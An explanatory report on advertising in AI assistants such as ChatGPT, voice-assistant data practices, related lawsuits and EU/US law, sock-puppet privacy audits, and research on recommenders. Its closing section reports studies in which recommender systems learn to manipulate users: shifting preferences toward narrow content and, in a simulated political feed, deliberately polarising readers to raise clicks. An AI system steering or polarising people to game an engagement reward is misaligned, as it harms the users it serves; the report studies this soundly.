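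OpenAI has also published early sales results, which *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) repeats. WeightWatchers paid 15.3% less for each customer attributed to ChatGPT than its average for customers from paid search. Attribution credits an advertisement with a sale that follows it, and some of those customers would have joined anyway. The result for Dose, a wellness brand, is better evidence of influence. The measurement company WorkMagic found a statistically significant rise in Dose's sales and estimated that 67% of the extra purchases came from new customers. OpenAI is working with WorkMagic and others on experiments that compare regions with and without advertisements. But OpenAI did not say how large the rise was, and it chooses which results to publish about the advertisements it sells.

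### The promise that answers stay independent

OpenAI says that advertisements never affect ChatGPT's answers. It runs the two on separate systems, and the model that writes the answers has no access to the advertisements unless a user shares one with it. But the answers can influence which advertisements a user sees, because OpenAI lists ChatGPT's personalised replies among the material it may use to select them. For example, a reply that suggests camping can lead to an advertisement for tents.

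Zoltan advises readers to treat OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT's answers are independent of advertising as a promise, because nobody outside OpenAI can verify it. Even if OpenAI keeps that promise, users may still confuse advice with advertising. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes a test that brings the two closer together by letting users who click on an advertisement discuss the purchase with a "Sponsored Agent" paid for by the business.

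The company also promises not to optimise for time spent and to put trust ahead of revenue. Keeping these promises means giving up some income from advertisers who pay by the view.

Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI when the advertisements began, after two years as a researcher working on safety policies and on how the company built and priced its models. She explained her decision in a New York Times essay, "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). She doesn't consider advertising unethical and accepts that AI is expensive to run. But people have told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs, and she worries that advertising based on this "archive", as she calls it in remarks quoted by Futurism, could manipulate them. She also doubts that OpenAI will keep its own rules once it depends on the income, according to The Decoder's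 *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer*.

In her essay, Hitzig, who knew OpenAI well, was forecasting what the company would do, not accusing it of having broken a promise. Events over the following six months partly support her forecast. OpenAI added purchase data, custom audiences and bidding for conversions, but it has kept its wording on independent answers and has held back personalisation in most of Europe, where the law makes it harder.

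Anthropic says in *Claude is a space to think* that it will keep its assistant, Claude, free of advertisements and of sponsored links beside conversations, arguing that these would be incompatible with an assistant that acts unambiguously in users' interests. The pledge removes advertising revenue as a reason to steer users, but Anthropic still gains when customers renew their subscriptions, and it could change its policy later.

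### Meta, Google and Microsoft

Meta doesn't put advertisements in conversations with its assistant, Meta AI. Zoltan reports that in December 2025 the company began using those conversations, both typed and spoken, to personalise Facebook and Instagram, but not in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. Meta excludes subjects it classes as sensitive, including health, religion, political views and sexual orientation.

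Elsewhere, users have no setting that stops Meta from doing this, though they can keep their WhatsApp chats separate by leaving WhatsApp out of Accounts Center, which links a person's Meta accounts. In Nissenbaum's terms, Meta takes what people tell one product and uses it for a new purpose in another. ChatGPT's advertisements at least appear beside the chat that prompted them, so users are more likely to notice the connection.

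Zoltan's comparison also covers Microsoft Copilot, which shows advertisements to signed-in users without a Microsoft 365 subscription and can use their chat history and memories to personalise the advertisements. Google places advertisements in its search engine's AI answers. Its Gemini app had none in early December 2026, although the company was recruiting someone to introduce them. Perplexity, an AI search company, phased out its advertisements in late 2025.

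### Recordings from voice assistants

Zoltan found that Amazon shows sponsored products in shopping chats and conversational advertisements on Alexa+. Amazon's most important legal case over Alexa concerned how long it kept recordings. In May 2023 the US Justice Department sued Amazon on behalf of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the country's consumer protection agency. The complaint alleged that Amazon kept children's voice recordings indefinitely by default, and sometimes kept the transcripts after parents asked it to delete the recordings. It also alleged that Amazon used unlawfully kept data to improve Alexa's understanding of children's speech.

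American law requires companies to delete data collected from children under 13 once they no longer need it for its original purpose. Amazon was accused of keeping children's recordings longer than this and using them to improve its product. It denied breaking the law but agreed to pay $25 million, delete certain data and stop using that data to develop its products, and the case ended without a trial. The allegation closely matches Zuboff's "behavioural surplus", since the recordings had already served the child's request. However, the complaint didn't depend on Amazon having steered any child towards a purchase.

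On 28 March 2025 Amazon withdrew "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", an option that let US owners of three Echo models convert speech to text on the device and send only the text to Amazon. The company said fewer than 0.03% of customers used the option and that its new AI features needed the computing power of its servers. Customers can still tell Amazon not to save recordings after processing them, but they then lose the feature that recognises who is speaking.

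Hardly anyone lost the option, so its removal is weaker evidence of a large increase in data collection. It is better evidence about consent, because some people had bought a speaker that could keep voice recordings from leaving their home, and a software change later took that choice away.

Apple and Google faced lawsuits over recordings that their assistants made by mistake. An assistant can mistake another word, or the sound of a zip, for its wake phrase and begin recording. In 2019 newspapers and broadcasters reported that contractors checking the accuracy of Siri and Google Assistant were hearing private conversations. The Belgian broadcaster VRT listened to more than 1,000 Google recordings and judged that 153 should never have been made.

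The plaintiffs in the Apple case alleged that Siri had recorded them without being asked and that Apple had disclosed the recordings to others. Two said they had seen advertisements for Air Jordan shoes and Olive Garden restaurants after talking about them. Apple agreed to pay $95 million to settle, with up to $20 for each device. It denied wrongdoing and said it had never used Siri data to build marketing profiles or sold the data to anyone. In January 2026 Google, which also denied wrongdoing, agreed to pay $68 million to settle similar claims about Google Assistant, including that it had used accidental recordings for targeted advertising.

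Because both companies settled, no court decided whether accidental recordings had ever influenced an advertisement. The plaintiffs' experiences are weak evidence that they did. Someone who talks about a pair of shoes has often also searched for them, or has a friend who did, and people remember the advertisement that matched a conversation better than the hundreds that didn't. The reports of contractors hearing private speech are much stronger evidence that the companies captured such speech, whether or not they used it for advertising. After the reports, Apple apologised and began asking users for permission before its staff listened to recordings.

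### Jury trials over addictive design

In March 2026 two American juries ruled against social media companies. One, in Los Angeles, heard the case of a 20-year-old woman, identified in court papers as K.G.M., who had started using YouTube and Instagram as a young child. She argued that features such as endless scrolling and autoplay had made her use compulsive and harmed her mental health. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial.

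The jury found that Meta and YouTube had designed their products negligently and had failed to warn of the danger. It awarded $3 million in compensation, with Meta responsible for 70%, and another $3 million in punitive damages. The companies rejected the findings, arguing that the plaintiff's difficulties had other causes, and said they would contest the verdict.

A day earlier, a jury in New Mexico had found that Meta violated the state's law on unfair practices. The state argued that the company had misled the public about how safe its platforms were for children. The jury imposed penalties of $375 million, and Meta said it would appeal. The case largely concerned Meta's public statements and the sexual exploitation of children, so it provides less evidence about engagement optimisation than the Los Angeles case does.

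American law generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The Los Angeles plaintiff avoided that protection by suing over design. Her lawyers questioned Mark Zuckerberg about internal targets for the time people spent on Instagram. The verdict is the first of its kind to connect features that raise engagement with injury to a particular user. A civil jury only has to find that a claim is more likely than not to be true, and these jurors were judging one person's history. They didn't estimate how much the design changes an average user's behaviour, and had no reason to consider whether it changed what the plaintiff bought.

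### The FTC's inquiry into AI companies

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.ai's maker, to explain how they test companion chatbots and how they make money from users' engagement. Those orders were for a study, but a later investigation could lead to enforcement. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, reportedly asking for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC can subpoena evidence long before it decides whether anyone has broken the law.

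### Which laws cover steering

No single law in Europe or the United States prohibits steering, but several rules cover parts of it. The example of the household whose assistant reorders a sponsored coffee shows the limits of each rule.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to a ban on manipulation. Since February 2025 it has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques when four further conditions are met:

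1. The technique materially distorts a person's behaviour, as its objective or as its effect.
2. It does so by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision.
3. The person takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

A parallel rule covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a difficult social or economic situation. Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A regulator doesn't have to show that the company meant to cause harm, because the rules cover a system's effects as well as its objectives. This avoids the problem that Susser and colleagues' definition has with systems that learn on their own to steer users. But an assistant that conceals a payment and makes a household pay €2 more for a bag of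 coffee would almost certainly not meet the fourth condition. The Act's preamble also allows ordinary advertising that complies with other laws.

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces. Article 25 forbids them to design interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise seriously impair their free choice, often called "dark patterns". Other articles ban advertising based on profiling children, or on profiling that uses sensitive data such as health or religion. The largest platforms must also offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's endless scrolling, automatic play, notifications and personalised recommendations broke the Act. Companies can respond to a preliminary finding before the Commission makes any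 decision.

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act has two large gaps. It doesn't apply to practices that EU consumer or data protection law already covers, and those laws cover most selling to consumers. The Act also defines an online platform as a service that spreads its users' content to the public, which fits a feed or a marketplace much better than a private conversation with an assistant.

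The EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive applies to any business that sells to consumers. A later amendment bans traders from showing search results without clearly disclosing any payment for a higher position. If "order more coffee" counts as a search, a hidden payment for the default brand would be illegal, however little it cost the household. It is less certain whether a single spoken suggestion counts as a search result.

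Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. This rule underlies the European rows in the table of ChatGPT's settings. OpenAI asks for consent before using past chats to personalise advertisements. For generic advertisements, it relies on "legitimate interests", a legal ground that doesn't require consent but gives people a right to object.

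PPC Land asks whether OpenAI is fair to people who refuse advertisements, who can either pay for a subscription or accept a free plan with fewer messages and without tools such as image generation. In 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, concluded that most large platforms could not obtain valid consent by offering only a choice between tracking and payment. It encouraged them to add a free version without behavioural advertising. OpenAI's arrangement seems closer to that advice than PPC Land suggests, because a European who refuses personalisation keeps the ordinary free plan with generic advertisements, and only someone who wants no advertisements at all must pay or lose features.

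The GDPR regulates the use of personal data, but companies can sometimes steer users without using any. For example, an assistant that suggests a sponsor's coffee to every user may raise no serious question of data protection. The proposed Digital Fairness Act is meant to address such practices more directly, including dark patterns, addictive design and unfair personalisation. It is not yet law. The Commission's work programme scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of 2026, after which the European Parliament and the member states must agree on a text.

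The United States has no general federal privacy law for businesses, so the FTC relies mostly on a ban on unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably about something that matters to their decision. Calling a sponsored coffee "a top result" could well be deceptive. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to them or to competition. The FTC can count a small loss to many people as substantial, so the ban might apply to the €2 coffee that the AI Act doesn't cover if ten million households bought it. A company would answer that customers could have avoided the loss by asking for another brand.

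The FTC has used its powers against designs that steer users. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion in refunds, to settle the agency's allegations that confusing screens led millions of people to join Prime unintentionally and that Amazon then made cancelling difficult. Amazon admitted no wrongdoing. The FTC relied partly on a law specific to online subscriptions, and it could compare what customers saw with what they had to click. AI assistants give each user different words, so there is no common screen to inspect in the same way.

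### Policies, settlements and verdicts as evidence

These documents differ in how much they prove. A privacy policy is a reliable guide to what a company has reserved the right to do, since a false statement in it could be deceptive under American law. That risk gives lawyers a reason to write broadly. OpenAI's statement that "we may receive information about purchases" doesn't show how often it receives that information or how much the information changes the advertisements. A complaint contains one side's allegations. A settlement reflects what both sides expected a trial to cost as well as the strength of the evidence, so Apple's $95 million settlement doesn't measure how much Siri overheard.

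The records provide good evidence that companies collect users' data, particularly voice recordings and data that pass between advertisers and platforms. They also document specific failures of consent, such as options that companies withdrew or switched on by default. They provide much weaker evidence that companies influence users' behaviour, because courts seldom need to compare people who saw an advertisement or a default with similar people who didn't.

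## Outside audits of what assistants do with user data

Outside researchers use sock-puppet audits to find out what companies do with people's data. They create fake accounts that differ in one controlled way and compare how a live system treats them.

### How an audit detects hidden uses of data

Suppose researchers suspect that the questions people ask a smart speaker affect the advertisements they see on the web. They set up two identical speakers with new accounts. For a week, they ask one speaker questions about fashion and ask the other, the control, nothing. They then visit the same websites from both accounts at the same times. If the fashion account keeps getting different advertisements, the questions are the most likely cause, because little else differs between the two.

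*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) explains that real users' accounts don't allow such a clean comparison because auditors can't give the same person a different history. The method is older than AI assistants. *Ads for Agents* (2026) traces it to studies such as one from 2013, in which Hannak and colleagues compared Google accounts with an identical control and found personalisation in 11.7% of search results. A year later, Datta and colleagues found that profiles marked as female received fewer advertisements for high-paying jobs.

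Auditors examine network traffic and advertising. Network traffic shows which companies' servers a device contacts, though encryption often hides what it sends. Advertisements and the prices advertisers bid to show them give indirect evidence of how companies use the data. Advertisers tend to bid more to reach people they already know something about, but bids also vary with the website and the day of the week, so researchers repeat their visits many times and test whether differences in bids are larger than chance would produce.

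### Alexa and the price of an advertisement

Iqbal and colleagues applied this method to Amazon's Echo speakers in *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem* (2022; final version 2023). They created nine personas, each with its own Amazon account, Echo and IP address. For each persona, they installed the 50 most-reviewed skills in one category, such as fashion, dating or religion, and had a computer voice speak the commands. A tenth account, the control, had an Echo but used no skills.

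The researchers built a router that recorded where the speakers sent data. Of the 450 skills, 446 contacted Amazon and 31 contacted outside companies, including the audio advertising services Megaphone and Podtrac. Less than a tenth of the traffic served advertising or tracking. Six skills contacted advertising or tracking services even though Amazon doesn't allow skills of their type to play advertisements. None of the six played any.

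Next, the researchers asked Amazon for copies of the accounts' data. The files listed advertising interests for three of the nine personas. As expected, Amazon listed fashion and beauty for the fashion account, but it oddly listed electronics and DIY tools for the health and fitness account.

To measure bids, the researchers visited 200 websites that run their advertising auctions in the visitor's browser, where anyone with the right software can read the bids. Installing skills made no discernible difference to the bids, but they rose after the speakers had heard commands. The table gives bids per thousand views. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the persona and the control really attracted the same bids.

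| Persona | Median bid | Mean bid | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.030 | 0.153 | – |
| Pets & Animals | 0.156 | 0.223 | 0.030 |
| Religion & Spirituality | 0.120 | 0.323 | 0.030 |
| Connected Car | 0.099 | 0.267 | 0.026 |
| Dating | 0.099 | 0.198 | 0.030 |
| Navigation & Trip Planners | 0.099 | 0.255 | 0.015 |
| Fashion & Style | 0.090 | 0.403 | 0.040 |
| Smart Home | 0.071 | 0.218 | 0.225 |
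| Wine & Beverages | 0.065 | 0.313 | 0.225 |
| Health & Fitness | 0.057 | 0.310 | 0.225 |

The researchers used a Mann–Whitney test, which ranks the bids for two accounts together and checks whether one account's bids tend to be higher. They also calculated an effect size, which is the probability that a bid for the persona beats a bid for the control, minus the probability of the reverse. It was 0.41 for the navigation persona, so its bids would beat the control's about 70% of the time if there were no ties. Nine independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would have a 37% chance of producing at least one false alarm, so the researchers adjusted the p-values upwards. Six of the nine personas still attracted significantly higher bids.

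For the six personas with significant results, the median bid was three to five times the control's. This is a fairer summary than the one in the paper's abstract, which reports bids "as much as" 30 times higher by comparing the highest bid for the health and fitness persona with the control's average bid. Taken as a whole, bids for that persona were not significantly higher than the control's.

Each persona had only one account, so the 25 rounds of visits after the commands measured the same ten accounts repeatedly, and a quirk of one account could have affected all of that persona's results. The earlier rounds make this less likely, because the accounts had attracted similar bids before anyone spoke to the speakers.

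The higher bids are good evidence that someone used Alexa data to profile the accounts. Amazon is the most likely source, since the navigation skills contacted no other company. But bids measure only what advertisers would pay for a chance to influence someone. They don't show that anyone's behaviour changed, because the users were invented and couldn't buy anything.

The advertisements themselves were weaker evidence. The researchers examined 255 from Amazon and found a few that matched a persona, such as one for a dehumidifier on the account that had used an air-quality skill. Others appeared on only one account but had no apparent connection to its persona. The religion account, for example, kept receiving advertisements for Amazon's Kindle and wifi routers.

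The audit also found that 41 advertisers synced cookies with Amazon. A cookie is an identifier that a website stores in a browser, and syncing lets two companies match their identifiers for the same browser. These partners synced with a further 247 companies. Syncing makes it possible to share data about a person, but the researchers couldn't see whether any Alexa data was shared this way, and Amazon did not send its own cookies to any advertiser. Amazon's partners bid more on average than other advertisers for most personas, but they also bid more for the control account, which had no history of using skills. The gap may therefore only mean that they are richer or keener advertisers.

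Amazon's privacy policy disclosed that the company collected Alexa interactions, but Iqbal and colleagues found no statement there or on Amazon's pages about Alexa that the company used them to infer interests for advertising. They did not report their findings to Amazon before releasing the preprint because they considered the practice part of the system's design, not a bug. Once Amazon learned of the research, it added the information to its Alexa Privacy Hub and device FAQs. The outside developers disclosed less. Only 188 of the 450 skills had a working link to a privacy policy, and 129 of those policies did not mention Alexa or Amazon.

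### Alexa, Google Assistant and Siri without outside apps

In *Echoes of Privacy*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhu and colleagues (2024) at Northeastern University and the University of Southern California tested whether voice assistants profile people who use no outside apps. They ran 1,171 experiments with 24,530 queries over 20 months, playing recorded questions to Alexa, Google Assistant and Siri from new accounts. The questions for each account were designed to suggest one characteristic, such as being married or wanting pet supplies. The researchers then checked the labels the companies had attached to the accounts, using Google's advertising settings and the copies of personal data that privacy laws oblige companies to provide. These labels are more direct evidence than bids because they come from the companies' own records.

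Amazon's labels depended on the kind of request. General questions about a type of product produced no labels within four weeks. When the researchers gave commands, such as adding an item to a shopping list, Amazon assigned the intended interest to all ten accounts for each of seven personas, after 7.7 days on average. An earlier audit by Iqbal and colleagues found that Amazon inferred interests even from commands to fashion and smart-home skills. Amazon may treat skills differently from its own functions, or it may have changed its practice between the two audits.

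Google's labels were demographic and much less accurate. Before the researchers asked a single question, Google had labelled 195 of 200 new accounts as homeowners and as people without children, and 194 as having a moderately high income. Four weeks after the first questions, it had assigned the intended label at these rates:

| Intended label | Accounts that received it after voice queries | Accounts that received it after web searches |
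|---|---|---|
| Renter | 80% | 100% |
| Married | 70% | 80% |
| Advanced degree | 50% | 60% |
| Single | 30% | 60% |
| In a relationship | 10% | 60% |
| Attending college | 0% | 60% |
| High school diploma | 0% | 20% |

Google never assigned the intended label to accounts that suggested a high or a low income, a bachelor's degree or children of any age. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues report an average accuracy of 48% for voice and 63% for web searches, but the voice average leaves out two education labels that only web searches produced. Including them lowers it to 34%. Web searches also produced labels in about two days, compared with 18 for voice. People worried about profiling therefore have more reason to worry about typing into Google than about speaking to its assistant.

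Voice profiling also seemed to become less accurate. Smaller tests in spring 2023 had found an average accuracy of 80% on four labels, but Google's accuracy on those labels was 25% or less in summer 2024.

The researchers found no labels from Siri in the data that Apple returned, although Apple's privacy policy allows it to infer interests for advertising. They also linked Google accounts to the iPhone, in case Google was profiling users from the searches that Siri passed to it, and found no new labels there. This is reassuring about Apple, but a company can hold information that it doesn't classify as a profile and doesn't include in the data it returns.

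Opting out worked where the researchers could test it. After they switched Google's personalisation off and on again, the accounts' labels reset to "Not Enough Info" and stayed that way for four weeks. Google also lets people correct individual labels. Amazon showed generic advertisements to people who opted out, but it offered no way to correct individual interests.

Critics' claims about inference are partly right. Amazon reliably turned shopping commands into advertising interests, but such inferences are obvious, like concluding that someone who adds dog food to a list wants pet supplies. Google tried to infer things that people hadn't stated outright, and it was often wrong. Wrong labels can still do harm if advertisers rely on them, but they make it less plausible that companies know a person's weaknesses precisely, at least from voice requests.

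### Who sees advertisements in ChatGPT

In August 2026 Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa published *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, which they describe as the first empirical study of advertising in chat products built on large language models. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, they created 91 accounts to represent people of different incomes and racial or ethnic groups, based on neighbourhood characteristics. They used 335 prompts in more than 127,000 conversations and received 3,602 advertisements from 191 advertisers, or about three for every hundred conversations.

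Accounts from neighbourhoods with lower median household incomes were more likely to see advertisements. The odds of seeing one fell by about 2% for each additional $1,000 of median income (odds ratio 0.98). Compounded over a $50,000 difference, this leaves about 36% of the original odds, although the true figure could be anywhere from 28% to 47% because 0.98 is rounded. In an invented example, if an account from a neighbourhood with a median income of $50,000 saw advertisements in 4% of conversations, an account from a $100,000 neighbourhood would see them in about 1.5%.

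The researchers found no significant relationship between race and advertising, but cautioned that their sample was too small to be conclusive. They also could not explain the effect of income. OpenAI may have inferred that some accounts had less money, or advertisers may have chosen certain places, since OpenAI lets a user's general location influence advertisements even when personalisation is off. The wording of the conversations could also have contributed. The result might also depend on how auditors signal income. *From Scroll to Sale* (2026), an audit of advertisements on TikTok, used the price of the user's device instead.

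The advertisements in the sample stood apart from ChatGPT's answers and mostly promoted companies rather than single products. Their placement fits OpenAI's promise to keep advertisements separate from answers, but it can't prove that sponsors have no effect on the text. SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* provides a slightly better test. In 96% of cases, the advertiser was not among the sources ChatGPT cited. If payment bought a place in the answers, sponsors would probably appear there more often. But an answer can favour a company without citing it, so this test would miss some kinds of bias.

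SE Ranking found advertisements on 26% of prompts with a commercial purpose. About one in seven of these advertisements were unrelated to the prompt. The share was 2.6% in the pets category, but more than half in the relationships category and in the news and politics category. Search Engine Land gives the example of an electricity provider's advertisement appearing after a question about newspaper subscriptions. Some critics fear that advertisers can bid on a user's intentions. If they can, these mismatches suggest that the system doesn't yet identify those intentions very well, or that it lacks suitable advertisers for many of them.

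It is unclear from the same data whether OpenAI followed its own rules. SE Ranking found advertisements on 29% of healthcare prompts, compared with under 3% in Google's AI Mode. In its February announcement, OpenAI ruled out advertisements near "health, mental health or politics", but its later help page narrowed "health" to personal health. An advertisement beside a question about the price of a dental plan might comply with the later wording but not the earlier one.

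### What chatbot websites send to other companies

Chatbot companies also install other firms' software on their websites, for example to provide customer support, count visits or measure advertisements. In *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) recorded what 20 popular chatbot websites sent to other companies when a new user typed "pregnancy test near me". They searched the traffic for the prompt, the user's name and email address, and the conversation's web address, including encoded or hashed versions.

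Seventeen of the 20 assistants shared some information with at least one outside company. The other three, Gemini, Meta AI and Duck.ai, contacted only their owners' services. This is weak evidence of how much data Google and Meta collect, since both run large advertising businesses and have less need to send data elsewhere.

The most serious exposure came from session replay, which records what appears on a page so that the website's owner can watch the visit later. Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn sent readable text from both the user's question and the chatbot's answer to Microsoft Clarity, a session replay service. Clarity also received the user's name and email address, because they appeared on the page. All three companies' privacy policies name some outside recipients but omit Clarity.

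Fifteen chatbots sent the conversation's web address or an identifier for it to a total of 29 destinations. The fifteen seem to include Gemini, which reported to Google's own analytics service, so only 14 may have sent these details to another company. An address lets the recipient connect separate pieces of information to the same chat, although it doesn't contain the conversation. If anyone with the link can open the page, the recipient can also read the text.

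Page titles revealed more, because some chatbots put words from the prompt into them and other companies' software collects titles automatically. The title of the Kimi chat reached Google's advertising service, while Claude and Manus sent theirs to Intercom, a customer-support company. Claude and Mistral also sent Intercom the user's name and email address as soon as the chat page loaded, before the user had asked for support.

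An analytics or support firm may process such data only on the chatbot company's behalf, so a transfer doesn't prove that anyone used the data for advertising. SeaArt's transfers are stronger evidence of advertising use. SeaArt contacted 13 advertising companies in one session and sent TikTok a hashed email address, which TikTok could match to the same person's activity on other websites.

These results support the claim that companies capture more data than their services need. Character.ai, for example, sent users' email addresses to an error-monitoring company and set the monitoring software to record their IP addresses. Jazlan and colleagues consider neither necessary for ordinary error monitoring. Many of the transfers seem to result from default settings, so some companies may be collecting or sharing more than they intended. The researchers tested each service with one prompt in Chrome.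 Unlike Chrome, Safari and Firefox block trackers, so their users may expose less data.

Seven of the chatbots offered a private mode, and none of the seven sent identifying information or conversation text to an outside company when the researchers used that mode. The notices shown when a private chat opens focus on storage and training, so few users are likely to know that private mode also limits tracking.

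User data can also leave an assistant through the outside tools it uses. Many assistants connect to these tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. An assistant may pass a user's location or preferences to a tool before it answers. *Ads for Agents* found 101,363 public servers that offer such connections. Few inserted advertisements into their results. Those that did matched the ads to the topic of the request but labelled them inconsistently. The researchers did not test whether the servers ask for more personal information than they need.

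### What only the companies can see

An auditor who watches the user's connection can't see where a company sends data after receiving it on its own servers. Microsoft Copilot also uses Clarity, but sends the data through Copilot's own web address. ChatGPT's website sent data to its own servers in formats associated with two outside analytics companies, Datadog and Statsig. Jazlan and colleagues could not see what happened to the data after that, so counts of outside recipients are minimums.

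Advertising auctions are harder to inspect in ChatGPT than on the open web. Iqbal and colleagues could read bids because some websites hold their auctions in the browser. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that OpenAI holds its auctions itself, using a language model to work out what a user wants over several messages. Auditors see the winning advertisement but not the losing bids or the model's estimate of the user's intentions. OpenAI's records could show whether poorer accounts received more advertisements because of their location, their conversations or advertisers' choices.

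Data requests are similarly limited because they return labels such as "Renters", and a system can predict from a long list of numbers that someone is ready to buy without labelling them that way. The audits found no labels for moods or moments of weakness, which is some evidence against the more alarming claims about what companies infer. To rule those claims out, researchers would need to examine what the companies' models predict and which data they use.

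They would also need company data to measure influence, for example from an A/B test that withholds personalised advertisements from some users.

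## Why a system trained on user behaviour may learn to change it

Software can change what people want even if nobody at the company planned it. A recommender system rewarded for clicks can get more of them by learning what people like and showing it to them, or by making people like things they will click on more reliably. The second method produces a preference shift, which is a change in what a user wants caused by the system's outputs. A click counts the same in either case, so training strengthens whichever behaviour brings in more clicks.

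### Planning for one session or for twenty

Suppose a video app can show a user either varied clips or only clips about one celebrity feud. In this invented example, varied clips produce 0.5 units of engagement per session. Feud clips produce only 0.4 at first, but each session of them has a 20% chance of getting the user interested in the feud. After that, they produce 0.9 per session.

A system that maximises engagement in the next session compares 0.5 with 0.4 and shows varied content. A system that plans over 20 sessions compares totals. Varied content earns 20 × 0.5 = 10. With narrow content, the chance that the user has not yet been drawn in by session t is 0.8^(t−1), so:

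expected engagement in session t = 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.8^(t−1)

This gives 0.4 in the first session, 0.5 in the second and 0.58 in the third, for a total of about 15.5 over 20 sessions. The running total for narrow content overtakes the total for varied content in the fourth session. The planner therefore shifts the user, although its only objective was to raise engagement. The one-step system would not start the shift, but if a friend drew the user into the feud, it would detect the higher engagement and show narrow content from then on.

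The example can also include a satisfaction score, which the user would give each session on reflection and the app never sees. Varied sessions score 0.6. Narrow sessions score 0.4 before the shift and 0.2 after it. On average, about five of the 20 narrow sessions come before the shift and 15 after, so satisfaction totals 12 with varied content and about 5 with narrow content. If the narrow clips were instead about chess, and the user came to love the game and scored the sessions after the shift 0.8, satisfaction would total about 14. Engagement is 15.5 whether the narrow clips are about the feud or chess, so a company that records only engagement can't distinguish the two cases.

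Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of the planner's calculation in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They consider a person with two possible sets of preferences and a system that can trigger a one-way change from one to the other. If the system can earn a higher long-run average reward after the change than it could without it, and it plans far enough ahead, its best strategy is to cause the change. Their proof assumes that each action has only one possible result, whereas the video example involves chance, but the comparison of 0.9 with 0.5 works the same way.

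Longer planning can also protect users. Clickbait gets a click now but makes people trust the next recommendation less, so a system that optimises only for the immediate click recommends it, while one that plans ahead may not. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one reason YouTube explored longer planning horizons.

### Incentives that training can reveal

Building a system that looks only one step ahead may not prevent it from shifting users' preferences. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) found that an incentive to change users may exist even if a one-step learner does not respond to it, because the benefit comes later. Other parts of the training process can then cause the system to act on that incentive.

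They tested this with a game in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point now and raises it by a full point in the next round. A learner that optimises only for the current round should not cooperate, and ordinary learners almost never did. The researchers then added an outer loop that trained many learners at once and regularly replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best. Many learners then cooperated, even though each still optimised only for the current round. Learners that happened to cooperate tended to score better, so the outer loop copied them.

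Technology companies also use outer loops when they compare versions of a product and release the one that performs best. Han and colleagues at Meta, for example, propose screening new versions of an assistant before release by their predicted rate of heart reactions. A version that changed users so that they gave more hearts would be more likely to pass, even if it was trained to optimise only its next reply.

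Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. Seeing a topic at the top of the page increased readers' interest in it, and readers who disliked the top story used the site less. Adding an outer loop made the recommender better at predicting clicks, but readers' interests also changed faster and further. The audience typically ended up as a single type of reader. A recommender judged on accuracy can therefore score better by driving away people whose clicks are hard to predict.

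### A simulated political feed

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) studied a recommender that plans ahead. The recommender showed each simulated reader 30 political articles, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time. A strongly left-wing reader initially clicked on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Under the simulation's rules, articles from the opposing side made partisan readers more likely to click on their own side's articles later, up to a limit of 75%. This simplifies a finding that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

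The recommender learned a three-stage strategy. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed a left-wing reader centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed the reader's politics. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing articles, which the reader seldom clicked. It then switched to left-wing articles, which the reader was now more likely to click. It did the reverse with right-wing readers. Centrists, whom it couldn't polarise, mostly got what they already liked.

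The second stage is the best evidence that the system was exploiting its influence, because the system gave up immediate clicks during it. However, a much simpler recommender earned similar rewards by choosing sources at random for the first third of the session and then staying with the one that had done best. The company in this simulation would have lost little by using the simpler method, yet repeated training runs kept producing the polarising one.

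### When people choose what they don't want

Engagement and welfare can also diverge when users' preferences stay the same. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform that wants to make its users happy but can observe only how long they stay. Each user has an impulsive side, which reacts to the current item, and a reflective side, which decides whether the visit is worthwhile. If an item triggers the impulse to continue, the user sees another one even if the reflective side doesn't want it.

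The model has four quantities. The average value of an item is v, and W is the value of whatever else the user could do with the time. After each item, the reflective side still wants more with probability q, and the impulsive side continues with probability p. If the user visits at all, the expected results are:

items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

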